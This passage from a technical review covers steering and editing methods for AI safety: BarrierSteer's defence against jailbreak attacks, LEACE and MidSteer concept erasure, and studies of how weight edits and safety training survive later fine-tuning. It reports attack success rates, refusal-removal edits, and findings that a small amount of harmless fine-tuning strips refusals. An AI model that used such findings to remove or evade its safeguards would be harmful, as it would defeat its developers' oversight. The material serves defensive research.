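That result depended heavily on κ. The harmful rate was 0.7 percent at κ = 0.03 and 9 percent at κ = 5, although the theorem holds equally for both. A small κ puts G far below the barrier scores. If all 14 barriers score exactly zero, G is −264 at κ = 0.01, the setting that produced the 0.86 percent, and only −0.5 at κ = 5. Some of the benefit may therefore come from very strong steering. The merging test used a strength of α = 1 and measured only harmful answers. In a separate test of the same model with four barriers, that strength raised refusals of harmless requests to 77 percent and cut the MMLU score from 56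 to 38.

### Safety, lost ability and running cost

The main test used 80 harmful requests that were not used to train the barriers, but the same nine attack methods as in training. A tenth, adaptive attack optimised its prompts against the defended model. The table shows percentages before and after applying BarrierSteer. GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics problems.

| Model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
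|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

BarrierSteer did better against the known attacks than all six alternatives on every model. The alternatives were a safety reminder in the prompt, fixed-vector addition, projection, ReFT-r1, Circuit Breaker (which trains adapters to disrupt the representations behind harmful answers) and SaP (which uses linear boundaries). SaP came closest but still let through 5 to 24 percent of the known attacks. BarrierSteer's advantage over fixed vectors comes from more than the choice of when to steer. When Tran and colleagues used the same barriers on Gemma to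 trigger a fixed addition or projection, 18.2 percent of attacks still succeeded with addition and 12.5 percent with projection.

Results against adaptive attacks are less even. On Gemma, projection held the attack success rate to 32 percent, better than BarrierSteer's 53, but it also cut the GSM8K score to 49.5. BarrierSteer's strength setting, α, also needed tuning for each model. The figures in the table match α = 0.1 for the first three models and 0.01 for Qwen. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73 percent of the time on Gemma, no better than with no defence. At 0.1, Qwen refused 60 percent of harmless requests.

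Qwen's mathematics score fell by almost half even at α = 0.001, and about as far under SaP, fixed addition and projection. The size of the correction is probably not the cause.

The correction adds little running time. Correcting a token took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for SaP, and generating a full set of test answers on Qwen took 39.4 seconds instead of 35.3.

### LEACE: hiding a concept from linear classifiers

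*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee that needs only averages and covariances, unlike BarrierSteer's theorem, which depends on a learned boundary. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, edits activations so that linear classifiers cannot detect a chosen concept.

A linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss (cross-entropy, for example), exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. Under such a loss, the classifier's average loss is at least as high as it would be if every activation equaled its class average. If those averages are all the same, the classifier would then receive the same input every time and could only make a constant guess.

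Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance, among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant):

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the earlier two-number example, activations averaged (5, 3) with the concept and (2, −1) without it. If the classes are equally common and the activations need no rescaling, LEACE moves both averages to (3.5, 1).

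A concept can still be detectable when the average activation is the same with and without it. Suppose an activation is a single number that is −2 or 2 with equal probability when the concept is present and always 0 when it is absent. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a classifier that checks whether the number is far from zero is right every time. If the concept is present half the time, even a hand-set threshold at 1 is right in three cases out of four. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which bounds convex losses but not accuracy.

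*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on photographs of faces, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs it reached 0.54 to 0.55, because averages estimated from one sample don't exactly match those of another. A small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90.

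Erasure can also fail to remove the behaviour that motivated it. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and tested a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. The gap between how often it recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. But when they refitted the classifier to the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

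He and colleagues proved that if a yes-or-no concept is correlated with a yes-or-no task, and the erased activations keep a linear signal for the task, then the concept stays linearly readable within at least one of the task's two groups. For example, a linear classifier can fail to detect gender across all biographies but still detect it among those of nurses. In chest X-rays, He and colleagues erased information about whether a chest tube was present, which is common in patients with a collapsed lung. The AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs fell from 0.91 to 0.73, yet an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.77.

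Linear erasure does affect language models' behavior, though. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from each layer in turn, because a later layer can convert what remains back into a linear signal. The loss of LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

Protecting against every nonlinear classifier is probably infeasible in general, as Belrose and colleagues conjecture, because a network could in principle store a concept in encrypted form. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) proved that nonlinear erasure is perfect if the erased representation is statistically independent of the concept and a decoder can rebuild the original representation from it and the concept's value. They don't guarantee that training will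 meet either condition, and they assume that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept.

### MidSteer: replacing one concept with another

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) connected this theory to ordinary steering in *MidSteer* by proving that projection, h − (d·h)d, is the same as LEACE when activations average zero and vary equally in every direction. Real activations rarely meet these conditions. When they don't, projection still equalises the averages but changes the activations more than necessary.

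They then looked for the smallest affine edit that replaces one concept with another. Subtracting twice the projection onto d gives a reflection, h − 2(d·h)d, which reverses a concept. This is optimal if every example belongs to one of two classes and the developer wants to swap them, but often she wants to change only one into the other. Suppose that horses lie along (1, 0) and motorcycles along (0, 1). The reflection that sends a horse at (2, 0) to (0, 2) also sends a motorcycle at (0, 2) to (2, 0).

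MidSteer sets a one-way condition, that the edited activations covary with the source concept as the original ones covaried with the target:

Cov(Ah + b, source) = Cov(h, target)

In the example, the edit moves (2, 0) to (0, 2) and leaves (0, 2) unchanged. Gaintseva and colleagues saw the same contrast in the image generator SDXL. Both MidSteer and the reflection version of LEACE turned horses into motorcycles. On prompts that asked for a motorcycle, the reflection version of LEACE reduced the image's match with "motorcycle" from 70.7 to 53.3, while MidSteer left it at 70.7.

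MidSteer is optimal only in the sense that it makes the smallest mean squared change of any affine map that meets the condition. This result assumes the true averages and covariances, which a developer can only estimate. The source concept must also have some linear trace at the chosen layer. If a developer replaces several concepts at once, none of their traces may be a combination of the others. The theorem does not cover the quality or safety of the output.

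When Gaintseva and colleagues replaced toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, the toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.371 to 0.281, with no loss of measured helpfulness. But they multiplied the edit by five to get this result, and the theorem proves optimality only for a multiplier of one.

### From activations to behaviour

On Gemma, the adaptive attack succeeded about half the time even though BarrierSteer's corrections obeyed the barrier rule by construction. The attack may have found activations that the classifier wrongly scored as safe, the corrections may have been too small to bring activations into the safe region, or later layers may have produced harmful text from activations inside it. The theorem rules out none of these, and Tran and colleagues say that they offer no worst-case guarantee.

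A safety margin would help if someone could bound the classifier's errors. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) designed a barrier that keeps the classifier's score a fixed distance above zero. Their method needs a smooth classifier, so they allow a smooth approximation of the real one. If the two scores never differ by more than 0.2, and the smooth score stays above 0.5, the real score stays above 0.3. The same arithmetic would extend the guarantee to actual harm only if the classifier's error were bounded for every activation an attacker could produce. That bound can't be established from a finite set of labelled answers, especially when attackers search for exceptions. Singh and colleagues limit their guarantee to the classifier's score in an idealised network without random token sampling.

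LEACE does not rely on the learned boundary, but its guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and the layers that process the erased activations are nonlinear. For both methods, the evidence linking the guarantee to the model's behaviour therefore comes from tests such as those in the table, and it is only as strong as the attacks tried.

The guarantees are also easy to lose. BarrierSteer's guarantee no longer holds once someone runs the weights without BarrierSteer. A developer can build an affine edit such as LEACE or MidSteer into the weights, where it is harder to leave out, but its theorem still applies only to the averages and covariances of the activations she measured. Further training changes those statistics and the activations that BarrierSteer's classifiers learned from, so she would have to measure or label the activations again before making the same claim about the new model.

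## Edits to a finished model under later fine-tuning

Further training can undo the behaviour a developer wanted from an edit, and any theorem about the edit may no longer apply. Companies that fine-tune an open model may not know that its developer edited it. In experiments on language and image models, edits often lost much of their effect after further training, in one case even though the edited weights hardly moved back towards their original values.

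### Building a projection into the weights

Some steering operations can become a permanent part of the model. Suppose that a layer multiplies an internal vector z by a weight matrix W and writes the result, h = Wz, to the residual stream. Removing the component of h along a unit direction d gives

h − d(d·h) = Wz − ddᵀWz = (W − ddᵀW)z

where ddᵀ is the matrix that projects any vector onto d. The bracket on the right doesn't depend on z, so a developer can compute it once and store it in place of W. This is weight-embedded steering. It adds nothing to the running cost, and people who copy the weights copy the edit too.

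In the earlier example, d = (0.6, 0.8). If W is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, the edited matrix has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). It sends (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), the same result as projecting while the model runs.

A constant offset can't go into W in this way. Adding a·d has to move every activation, including one that is zero, but a matrix multiplied by a zero vector always gives zero. A layer could hold the constant in a bias, a learned vector that it adds after the multiplication, but the Llama models have no biases at these points, and Glass and colleagues edited only matrices. To strengthen a behaviour they used amplification instead:

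W + a·ddᵀW

With a = 0.5, a component of 2 along d becomes 3. A component of zero stays at zero, so amplification cannot produce a behaviour that the model doesn't already show to some degree.

### Two edits, five models and two kinds of fine-tuning

Glass and colleagues built two such edits into five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit removed refusal. To test it, they gave each model 100 harmful requests and had a separate language model judge whether each request was refused. The other edit shortened answers, which they measured by counting the tokens in each model's answers to 300 open-ended questions that came with a request for a very brief summary.

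Glass and colleagues then fine-tuned every weight in the edited models, which they regard as the worst case for an edit. The supervised runs used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They estimate that about 0.1 percent of OpenOrca's answers are refusals, or some 260 examples. The other runs used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a reward model and prompts from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. In these runs, harmful answers received low scores, but the models saw no examples of refusals.

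A preservation score measures how much of the edit's effect remained:

preservation = (original − fine-tuned) / (original − edited)

The table gives the preservation scores in brackets. A score of 1 means the edit's full effect remained after fine-tuning, and 0 means the behaviour returned to its original level. Llama-3-8B refused 98 percent of the harmful requests originally, 4 percent after the edit, and 45 percent after supervised fine-tuning, so its score is (0.98 − 0.45) / (0.98 − 0.04) = 0.56.

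| Model | Refusal rate: original → edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF | Answer length: original → edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 → 0.08 | 0.63 (0.38) | 0.08 (1.00) | 82 → 53 | 53 (1.00) | 55 (0.95) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 → 0.01 | 0.51 (0.47) | 0.01 (1.00) | 170 → 85 | 70 (1.18) | 77 (1.09) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 → 0.04 | 0.45 (0.56) | 0.03 (1.01) | 130 → 76 | 64 (1.22) | 75 (1.02) |
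| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 → 0.12 | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.14 (0.98) | 31 → 17 | 27 (0.29) | 15 (1.13) |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.62 (−0.04) | 0.10 (0.89) | 127 → 72 | 128 (−0.03) | 75 (0.96) |

On average, the refusal edit lost 69 percent of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2 percent under RLHF. The brevity edit lost 27 percent under supervised fine-tuning and nothing under RLHF. Chance variation between runs probably does not explain these differences, since five repeats of one condition gave refusal rates between 0.13 and 0.16.

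RLHF weakened the edits less than supervised fine-tuning did. Glass and colleagues partly credit the training algorithm for this in their abstract, but in their methods section they warn against comparing the two regimes. The regimes used different data, and only the supervised data contained written refusals. The supervised runs also took 1,024 steps, compared with about 420 for RLHF, and used ten times the learning rate. Any of these differences could explain the result.

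Glass and colleagues propose that an edit fades to the extent that the training data opposes it. OpenOrca contains refusals, which oppose the first edit, but little that directly opposes short answers. This explanation fits the three Llama models but fits SOLAR poorly, because SOLAR lost the whole brevity effect on the same data. Qwen lost most of it too, though its effect was only about ten tokens to begin with. Glass and colleagues didn't vary the share of opposing examples, so the explanation is plausible but rests on only two datasets.

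The preservation score also somewhat overstates the loss, since the edit still had some effect in all five models after fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues put unedited models through the same supervised fine-tuning, and those models refused 94 percent of the harmful requests on average, compared with 61 percent for the edited ones. Even SOLAR, which had a preservation score below zero, refused 62 percent, compared with 79 percent for its unedited counterpart.

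### The behaviour returned without the edit being reversed

The obvious explanation for the returning refusals is that training gradually restored the weights that the edit had changed. Glass and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly the edited matrices wrote along the steering direction at each stage:

weight recovery = (|dᵀW after fine-tuning| − |dᵀW edited|) / (|dᵀW original| − |dᵀW edited|)

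If the original strength was 10, the edit reduced it to 0, and fine-tuning brought it to 0.1, weight recovery would be 1 percent. Recovery averaged 0.4 percent across all 20 combinations of model, edit and training regime, and no run reached 2 percent. For the refusal edit under supervised fine-tuning, where 69 percent of the behavioural effect disappeared, it averaged 1 percent. Weight recovery did not correlate significantly with behavioural recovery (r = 0.23, p = 0.32).

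Relative to the original weights, fine-tuning changed the matrices about 2.9 times as much along the edited direction d as along random directions. But the change along d was small, averaging 1.2 percent of the original strength, and it did not much resemble what the edit had removed. In the six runs where the comparison was possible, the cosine similarity between the new pattern along d and the original one averaged 0.071, which is close to orthogonal.

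Fine-tuning can bring back a behaviour without restoring the component that the edit removed. As a toy example, suppose a network refuses whenever its components along d and a second direction add up to more than 3, and a harmful request produces components of 4 and 1. The edit removes the component along d, so the total falls to 1 and the network answers. If fine-tuning then raises the second component to 3.5, the network refuses again, although the component along d is still zero.

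Glass and colleagues suspect something like this but did not identify the mechanism. They measured only the matrices that held the edit, so they would have missed compensating changes elsewhere. They also did not test whether the old direction still governs refusal after fine-tuning. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that it does. When recomputed during ordinary instruction tuning, the refusal direction drifted in all three families of unedited models tested, most sharply early in training. A direction measured before fine-tuning may therefore describe the later model poorly.

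If a developer publishes an edited model and a customer fine-tunes it, an inspector who compares the weight matrices would find the edit more than 98 percent intact and might conclude that the model still behaves as the developer intended. For Qwen3-14B, that conclusion would be wrong most of the time, since the fine-tuned model went back to refusing 86 percent of the harmful requests. Tracking only the component along d could lead to the same mistake. Checking whether the model still behaves as intended requires behavioural tests.

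Glass and colleagues recommend rerunning those tests after any further training. They prefer steering at run time where the developer controls the software that runs the model, because the developer can recompute the vector for the fine-tuned model.

### Edited facts fade as well

Edits to single facts might last longer than edits to refusal. Refusal is a broad habit that training examples can easily reward or discourage, while a single fact is much narrower and unlikely to come up in ordinary fine-tuning data. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested how long edited facts last in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, using 254 configurations that varied the model, the editing method, the number of edits and the kind of fine-tuning.

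The experiments used three methods to change facts in a model. MEMIT finds the feed-forward layers where the model seems to recall facts, then calculates a change to the weights and spreads it over several of those layers. AlphaEdit works similarly but restricts the change to directions that the model's existing knowledge doesn't use. MEND trains a small extra network that turns one example of the new fact into a change to the weights.

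After editing the models, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned them on commonsense questions or on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They either updated all the weights or used LoRA or DoRA, a LoRA variant that treats the length and direction of weight vectors separately. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 edits that succeeded on a question-answering test before and after fine-tuning on the commonsense questions.

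| Model | Method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA or DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99 | 85 | 99 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99 | 82–85 | 99 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 78 | 44–45 | 81 |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93 | 55 | 25 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 51 | 46–47 | 10 |
| Llama-2-7B | AlphaEdit | 93 | 50–52 | 24 |

Averaged over these three models and 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits, the success rate fell by 38 percent of its starting value under full fine-tuning and by 29 to 30 percent under LoRA and DoRA. The fall under full fine-tuning ranged from 4.5 percent for GPT-J to 74 percent for Llama-2. LoRA and DoRA lowered the success rate of GPT-J's edits more than full fine-tuning did, so a developer can't count on a lighter fine-tuning method to preserve an edit. MEND's results varied less between models. With DoRA, its success rate on the same test fell by 17 to 19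 points in all four models tried.

The survival of edits also depended on the training data. When GPT-J had 100 MEMIT edits, 90 percent of them still succeeded after DoRA training on the commonsense questions, but only 76 percent did after training on HotpotQA. Cheng and colleagues suggest that data rich in facts does more damage to edited facts.

Average success rates can also hide how many individual edits changed. When GPT-J was fully fine-tuned after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, 18 percent of the successful edits failed, but the score on a second, easier test fell by only 3 points because other edits started to work. One edit was supposed to make the model name English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited model answered "United States" and gave the intended answer only after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues think that edits made in one batch can block each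 other, and that fine-tuning sometimes removes the blocking edit.

### Why AlphaEdit might be fragile

AlphaEdit lost more than MEMIT in many settings, and on GPT2-XL under full fine-tuning the contrast was extreme. Cheng and colleagues trace this to the feature that makes AlphaEdit attractive. The method chooses a weight change Δ that has no effect on the inputs k associated with existing knowledge:

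Δk = 0, and therefore (W + Δ)k = Wk

Such inputs lie in the null space of Δ, and the edit uses the remaining directions. For example, if all existing knowledge uses inputs along (1, 0) and the new fact uses (0, 1), AlphaEdit changes only the second column of the matrix, which leaves old answers unchanged. But if the fine-tuning examples also lie along (1, 0), the second column doesn't affect their loss, so training could alter it and damage the new fact.

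This hypothesis is reasonable, but it leaves out a step. In the example, plain gradient descent would not alter the second column either, because the gradient for each column is proportional to the corresponding input, which is zero, so something else must disturb the edit. The fine-tuning examples might use some of those leftover directions, or changes in earlier layers might shift the input that used to bring up the new fact. LoRA could also disturb the edit because one of its two thin matrices starts with random values and so affects directions that the training data never uses. Cheng and colleagues did not test these possibilities separately.

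In some cases, AlphaEdit also had more working edits to lose. On Llama-2, it lost over 40 points under LoRA fine-tuning, while MEMIT lost about 5. Slightly more of AlphaEdit's edits still worked afterwards, because MEMIT had installed only half of its edits before fine-tuning.

### Confidence, and what replaces a lost fact

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edited facts with facts a model had learned in pretraining. They edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL with several methods and tracked 100 unedited facts. Before fine-tuning, they removed any training text that contained key words from the facts, so that the data could neither contradict nor reinforce them.

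Under later fine-tuning, edited facts mostly faded faster than pretrained ones. Editing reduced the share of pretrained facts that the model got right from 100 to about 80 percent, but fine-tuning then left that share almost unchanged. The model's confidence in a fact did not predict how well it would last. With ROME, a method that rewrites one layer, the edited model gave its new answers an average probability above 99 percent, compared with about 60 percent for the pretrained facts, but the new answers were the ones it lost. Wen and Zhang suggest that pretraining teaches a fact through many phrasings and spreads it over many layers, while an edit puts one phrasing in one place.

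When an edited fact fades, the original one doesn't necessarily come back. GPT-2 XL originally completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft". Wen and Zhang changed the answer to "Apple", which then had a probability of 0.992. After two passes of fine-tuning on unrelated web text, the most likely answer was "Intel", and neither Apple nor Microsoft was among the top three. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern when editing changed one answer from Paris to Philadelphia and fine-tuning then changed it to London. They found that fine-tuning moved the activations much further than editing had, and in a nearly unrelated direction. Glass and colleagues similarly found that training didn't move the weights back along the direction of the edit.

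Wen and Zhang seem to disagree with Cheng and colleagues about whether freezing the edited layers protects edits. Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and found that edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. The layers they trained were far from the edit. Cheng and colleagues reported that freezing the edited layers did not help. In Llama-2 with 100 AlphaEdit edits, edit success fell from 96 to 72 percent when they trained only the other layers, but was 98 percent when they trained all layers.

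That 98 percent is doubtful, however. Elsewhere, the same paper reports 48 to 66 percent for Llama-2 with these edits after training all layers, and lists 98 percent as a GPT2-XL result. The corresponding figure for 1,000 edits, 90.55 percent, is also identical to a GPT2-XL result. If the comparison used the wrong model's numbers by mistake, freezing helped in both studies, though it didn't preserve all the edits in Llama-2.

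### Safety edits in image models

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, tested edits that act as safeguards, unlike refusal removal or a changed fact. They edited models that generate images from text and then fine-tuned them. The safety edits used Unified Concept Editing, which changes attention matrices so that a prompt for something violent or sexual, for instance, produces a harmless picture instead. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the fine-tuning data in the safety test was 1,220 pictures in the style of the manga series Naruto, which has no obvious connection to the edit.

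People then judged the images each version produced from 50 risky prompts. Stable Diffusion also has a filter that puts a black square in place of any image it flags as explicit.

| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Edited | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Edited, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
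| Edited, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| FLUX, original | 37 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Edited | 43 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Edited, then fine-tuned | 40 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The number of unsafe images rose after every kind of fine-tuning, and with LoRA it ended slightly above its level before the edit. Full fine-tuning produced six more unsafe images but seven fewer black ones, so part of the increase may be images that the filter would previously have blocked. The filter is less likely to explain the LoRA result, with nine more unsafe images and only three fewer black ones. On FLUX, which produced no black images, the unedited model gave 9 unsafe images after fine-tuning and the edited model gave 7, so little of the edit's benefit was left. With 50 prompts, a difference of two images is weak evidence that any benefit remained.

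Another edit, against gender stereotypes, lasted better. He, Liu and colleagues scored images of six professions on a gender ratio where 0.5 is an even split. The average was 0.77 in the original Stable Diffusion and 0.55 after the edit, and it stayed between 0.49 and 0.61 after four kinds of fine-tuning. Some individual professions shifted more than the average. The score for chief executives fell from 0.88 to 0.50 with the edit, then rose to 0.70 after full fine-tuning. Their conclusion that edits generally fail to persist is too strong for this edit.

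### Would an added safeguard last?

The 69 percent loss was measured on a refusal edit that removed a safeguard, so it does not show how quickly safeguards added by steering decay. As the edit's effect faded, the model returned to behaviour its developers had trained into it, and safety improved. An edit that adds a safeguard might fade more quickly, because the model's earlier training favours the behaviour that the edit suppresses, or more slowly, if nothing in the new data rewards that behaviour.

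Fine-tuning can also pull a model away from its safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models with their safeguards intact and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples that contained no refusals. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers to the test requests rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. Additional safety training beforehand lowered the starting rate to zero, but the same 100 examples raised it to 60 or 86 percent, depending on the amount of safety data. When the model without the extra safety training was fine-tuned with LoRA, its rate was only 2.4 percent after 100 examples but reached 44.8 percent after 5,000.

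Supervised fine-tuning on general instructions restored refusal in one experiment and destroyed it in the other. The most likely reason is the few hundred refusals in OpenOrca, although Guo and colleagues also used a learning rate five times as high. If the outcome depends on the content of the data, neither a trained safeguard nor an edited one has a fixed durability.

Guo and colleagues also found a counterpart to recovery without reversal. When they translated the activations at each layer into the words that the model was leaning towards, the signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers of the damaged model, but the signal for compliance grew faster and overtook it. Ten examples of refusal were then enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero. The safeguard had stopped working while much of what it relied on was still there, just as Glass and colleagues'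 edit stayed in the weights after it had stopped working. (Knowledge that a developer has tried to remove can return quickly for similar reasons.)

The best evidence on edits that strengthen a safeguard comes from Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*. Their method needs the weights from before and after safety training. It takes the difference between them, ΔW, keeps the part that lies along its few strongest directions, and adds some more of it:

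new W = W before + ΔW + α × (strongest part of ΔW)

If safety training moved a weight from 2 to 3 along one of those directions, α = 1.25 moves it further, to 4.25. The aim is to move the model far enough in the safe direction that ordinary fine-tuning won't make it unsafe again.

Perin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B to refuse harmful requests, applied this method to them, and then fine-tuned them. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models answered afterwards. Dolly and Alpaca are general instruction datasets, and the "identity" data trains a model to regard itself as an assistant that always obeys.

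| Model and amount of safety training | Fine-tuning data | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 65,600 examples | Dolly | 52 | 7 |
| Llama-2-7B, 65,600 examples | Alpaca | 32 | 9 |
| Llama-2-7B, 65,600 examples | Identity | 84 | 42 |
| Llama-2-7B, 22,500 examples | Alpaca | 69 | 56 |
| Llama-2-7B, 22,500 examples | Identity | 69 | 81 |
| Mistral-7B, 65,600 examples | Alpaca | 69 | 66 |
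| Mistral-7B, 65,600 examples | Identity | 37 | 3 |

Editing a finished model can make a safeguard much more durable, but it doesn't do so reliably. The edit worked best on the Llama model with the most safety training, gave Mistral almost no protection against fine-tuning on Alpaca, and made one case worse. More intensive fine-tuning also weakened the protection. When Perin and colleagues trained on Dolly for longer and at higher learning rates, the most helpful edited model answered 33 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 60 percent for the most helpful unedited model. When the edit was too strong, models produced nonsense.

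LoX amplifies a safeguard that training had already created, so it doesn't show how long a new safeguard would last if a developer created it by steering alone. The closest test in Glass and colleagues' experiments is the brevity edit, which survived supervised fine-tuning in three of five models. They did not run the same fine-tuning on models trained in the ordinary way to give short answers, so their results don't show whether the edit was less durable than training.

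## Assigning concepts to chosen dimensions during training

To steer a finished model, a developer first has to find the direction that represents a concept. Further training may move that direction, so she has to find it again afterwards. She could avoid the search by choosing dimensions for the concept in advance and training the network to represent it there.

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) developed a method that fixes the positions of a few chosen concepts and lets the network arrange the others, described in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*. They give two reasons why this might suit large models. First, networks become harder to reshape as training goes on, which favours setting the structure early. Second, only a small share of a large model's concepts are relevant to safety, so reserving places for them should leave the rest of the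 network free. They tested the method on a tiny network that handles colours, where it is easy to see whether a concept is missing.

### How Sparse Concept Anchoring works

The network is an autoencoder whose inputs are colours, each given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. An encoder turns the colour into an activation z, a list of four or five numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the colour from z. The task loss is the squared difference between the original colour and the rebuilt one.

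Before the activation reaches the decoder, the network divides it by its length:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

Every activation now has length one, so only its direction carries information, and the dot product of two activations is their cosine similarity. The normalization is part of the architecture, so it applies to every input. The remaining constraints are loss terms, so training may satisfy them only partly.

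The separation term keeps activations from crowding together:

separation = average of (ẑᵢ·ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over all pairs in a batch

Because the power is high, a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99 contributes 0.37 to the term, while a pair at 0.9 contributes less than 0.00003. The term therefore pushes apart colours that nearly coincide and hardly affects the others.

The anchor term attracts a concept to a chosen unit direction v, and applies only to examples that carry the concept's label:

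anchor = 1 − ẑ·v

For red, Fraser and Wielopolski chose the anchor v = (1, 0, 0, 0). An activation on the anchor has a loss of 0, one at a right angle to it has a loss of 1, and (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has a loss of 0.4. A concept that needs more than one direction can have several dimensions, and the loss is then the sum of the squared components outside them. Fraser and Wielopolski used this version to pull vivid colours into the first two dimensions, where they formed a colour wheel.

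Attraction doesn't stop other colours from using red's dimension. To reserve it, two repulsion terms apply to every example, with or without a label:

ẑ₁² and max(0, −ẑ₁)

The squared term pushes activations in dimension 1 toward zero from both sides, and the other term adds a penalty when they are negative, the side opposite red. At ẑ₁ = −0.5, the squared term is 0.25 and the other term is 0.5. At ẑ₁ = 0.5, the squared term is still 0.25, but the other term is 0.

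The total loss is the task loss plus each term in use multiplied by its own coefficient. Some terms conflict. For example, a labelled red example at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) has no anchor loss but the largest possible squared penalty. Fraser and Wielopolski dealt with this by changing the coefficients during training. Repulsion started strong and cleared the dimension, the anchor term took over at around step 200 of 1,500, and by step 750 the squared penalty was close to zero. They found no fixed coefficients that worked well, so the developer has to tune a schedule as well as choose a location.

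The labels were few and deliberately unreliable, to imitate what a developer might have for an abstract concept. Each run drew 96,064 samples from a grid of 512 colours. Pure red was labelled 8 percent of the time, and other shades were labelled less often the further they were from red. This came to about 83 red labels per run, or 0.09 percent of the samples, of which about 15 would have fallen on pure red itself. This number is a poor guide to how many labels a language model would need, because the network saw each colour almost 190 times, whereas a language model sees most sentences rarely and in many different contexts.

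### Suppressing and deleting red

Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks for each experiment, varying only the random starting point, and reported detailed results for one of them. In the first experiment, red had an anchor but not a dimension of its own.

Their reversible intervention, suppression, projects out the anchor direction while the network runs. Pure red lies almost exactly on the anchor, so the projection leaves almost nothing of it, and the decoder has to produce a colour from its biases alone. If the result is middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the mean squared error for pure red, (1, 0, 0), is

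⅓ × [(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] = 0.25

The measured error was 0.284. Fraser and Wielopolski's estimate of 0.25, which they call a theoretical bound, assumes that the decoder produces middle grey, so the true error can be higher or lower. The decoder produced a dark grey instead, and a value of about 0.08 in all three channels would give the measured error.

For other colours, the projection removes a component of length cos θ, where θ is the angle between the colour's activation and the anchor. If the decoder is roughly linear, the squared error should scale with cos² θ, so a colour at 60 degrees should have a quarter of red's squared error. In the reported network, squared similarity to red explained 99 percent of the variation in error.

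The method's main attraction is that its side effects are predictable. On *concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, a Manifund funding page where he posts progress reports, Fraser argues that geometry bounds the side effects before anyone intervenes. The geometry gives the exact length of the piece removed, but how much the output then changes depends on the decoder, and Fraser and Wielopolski found that relationship by measuring it.

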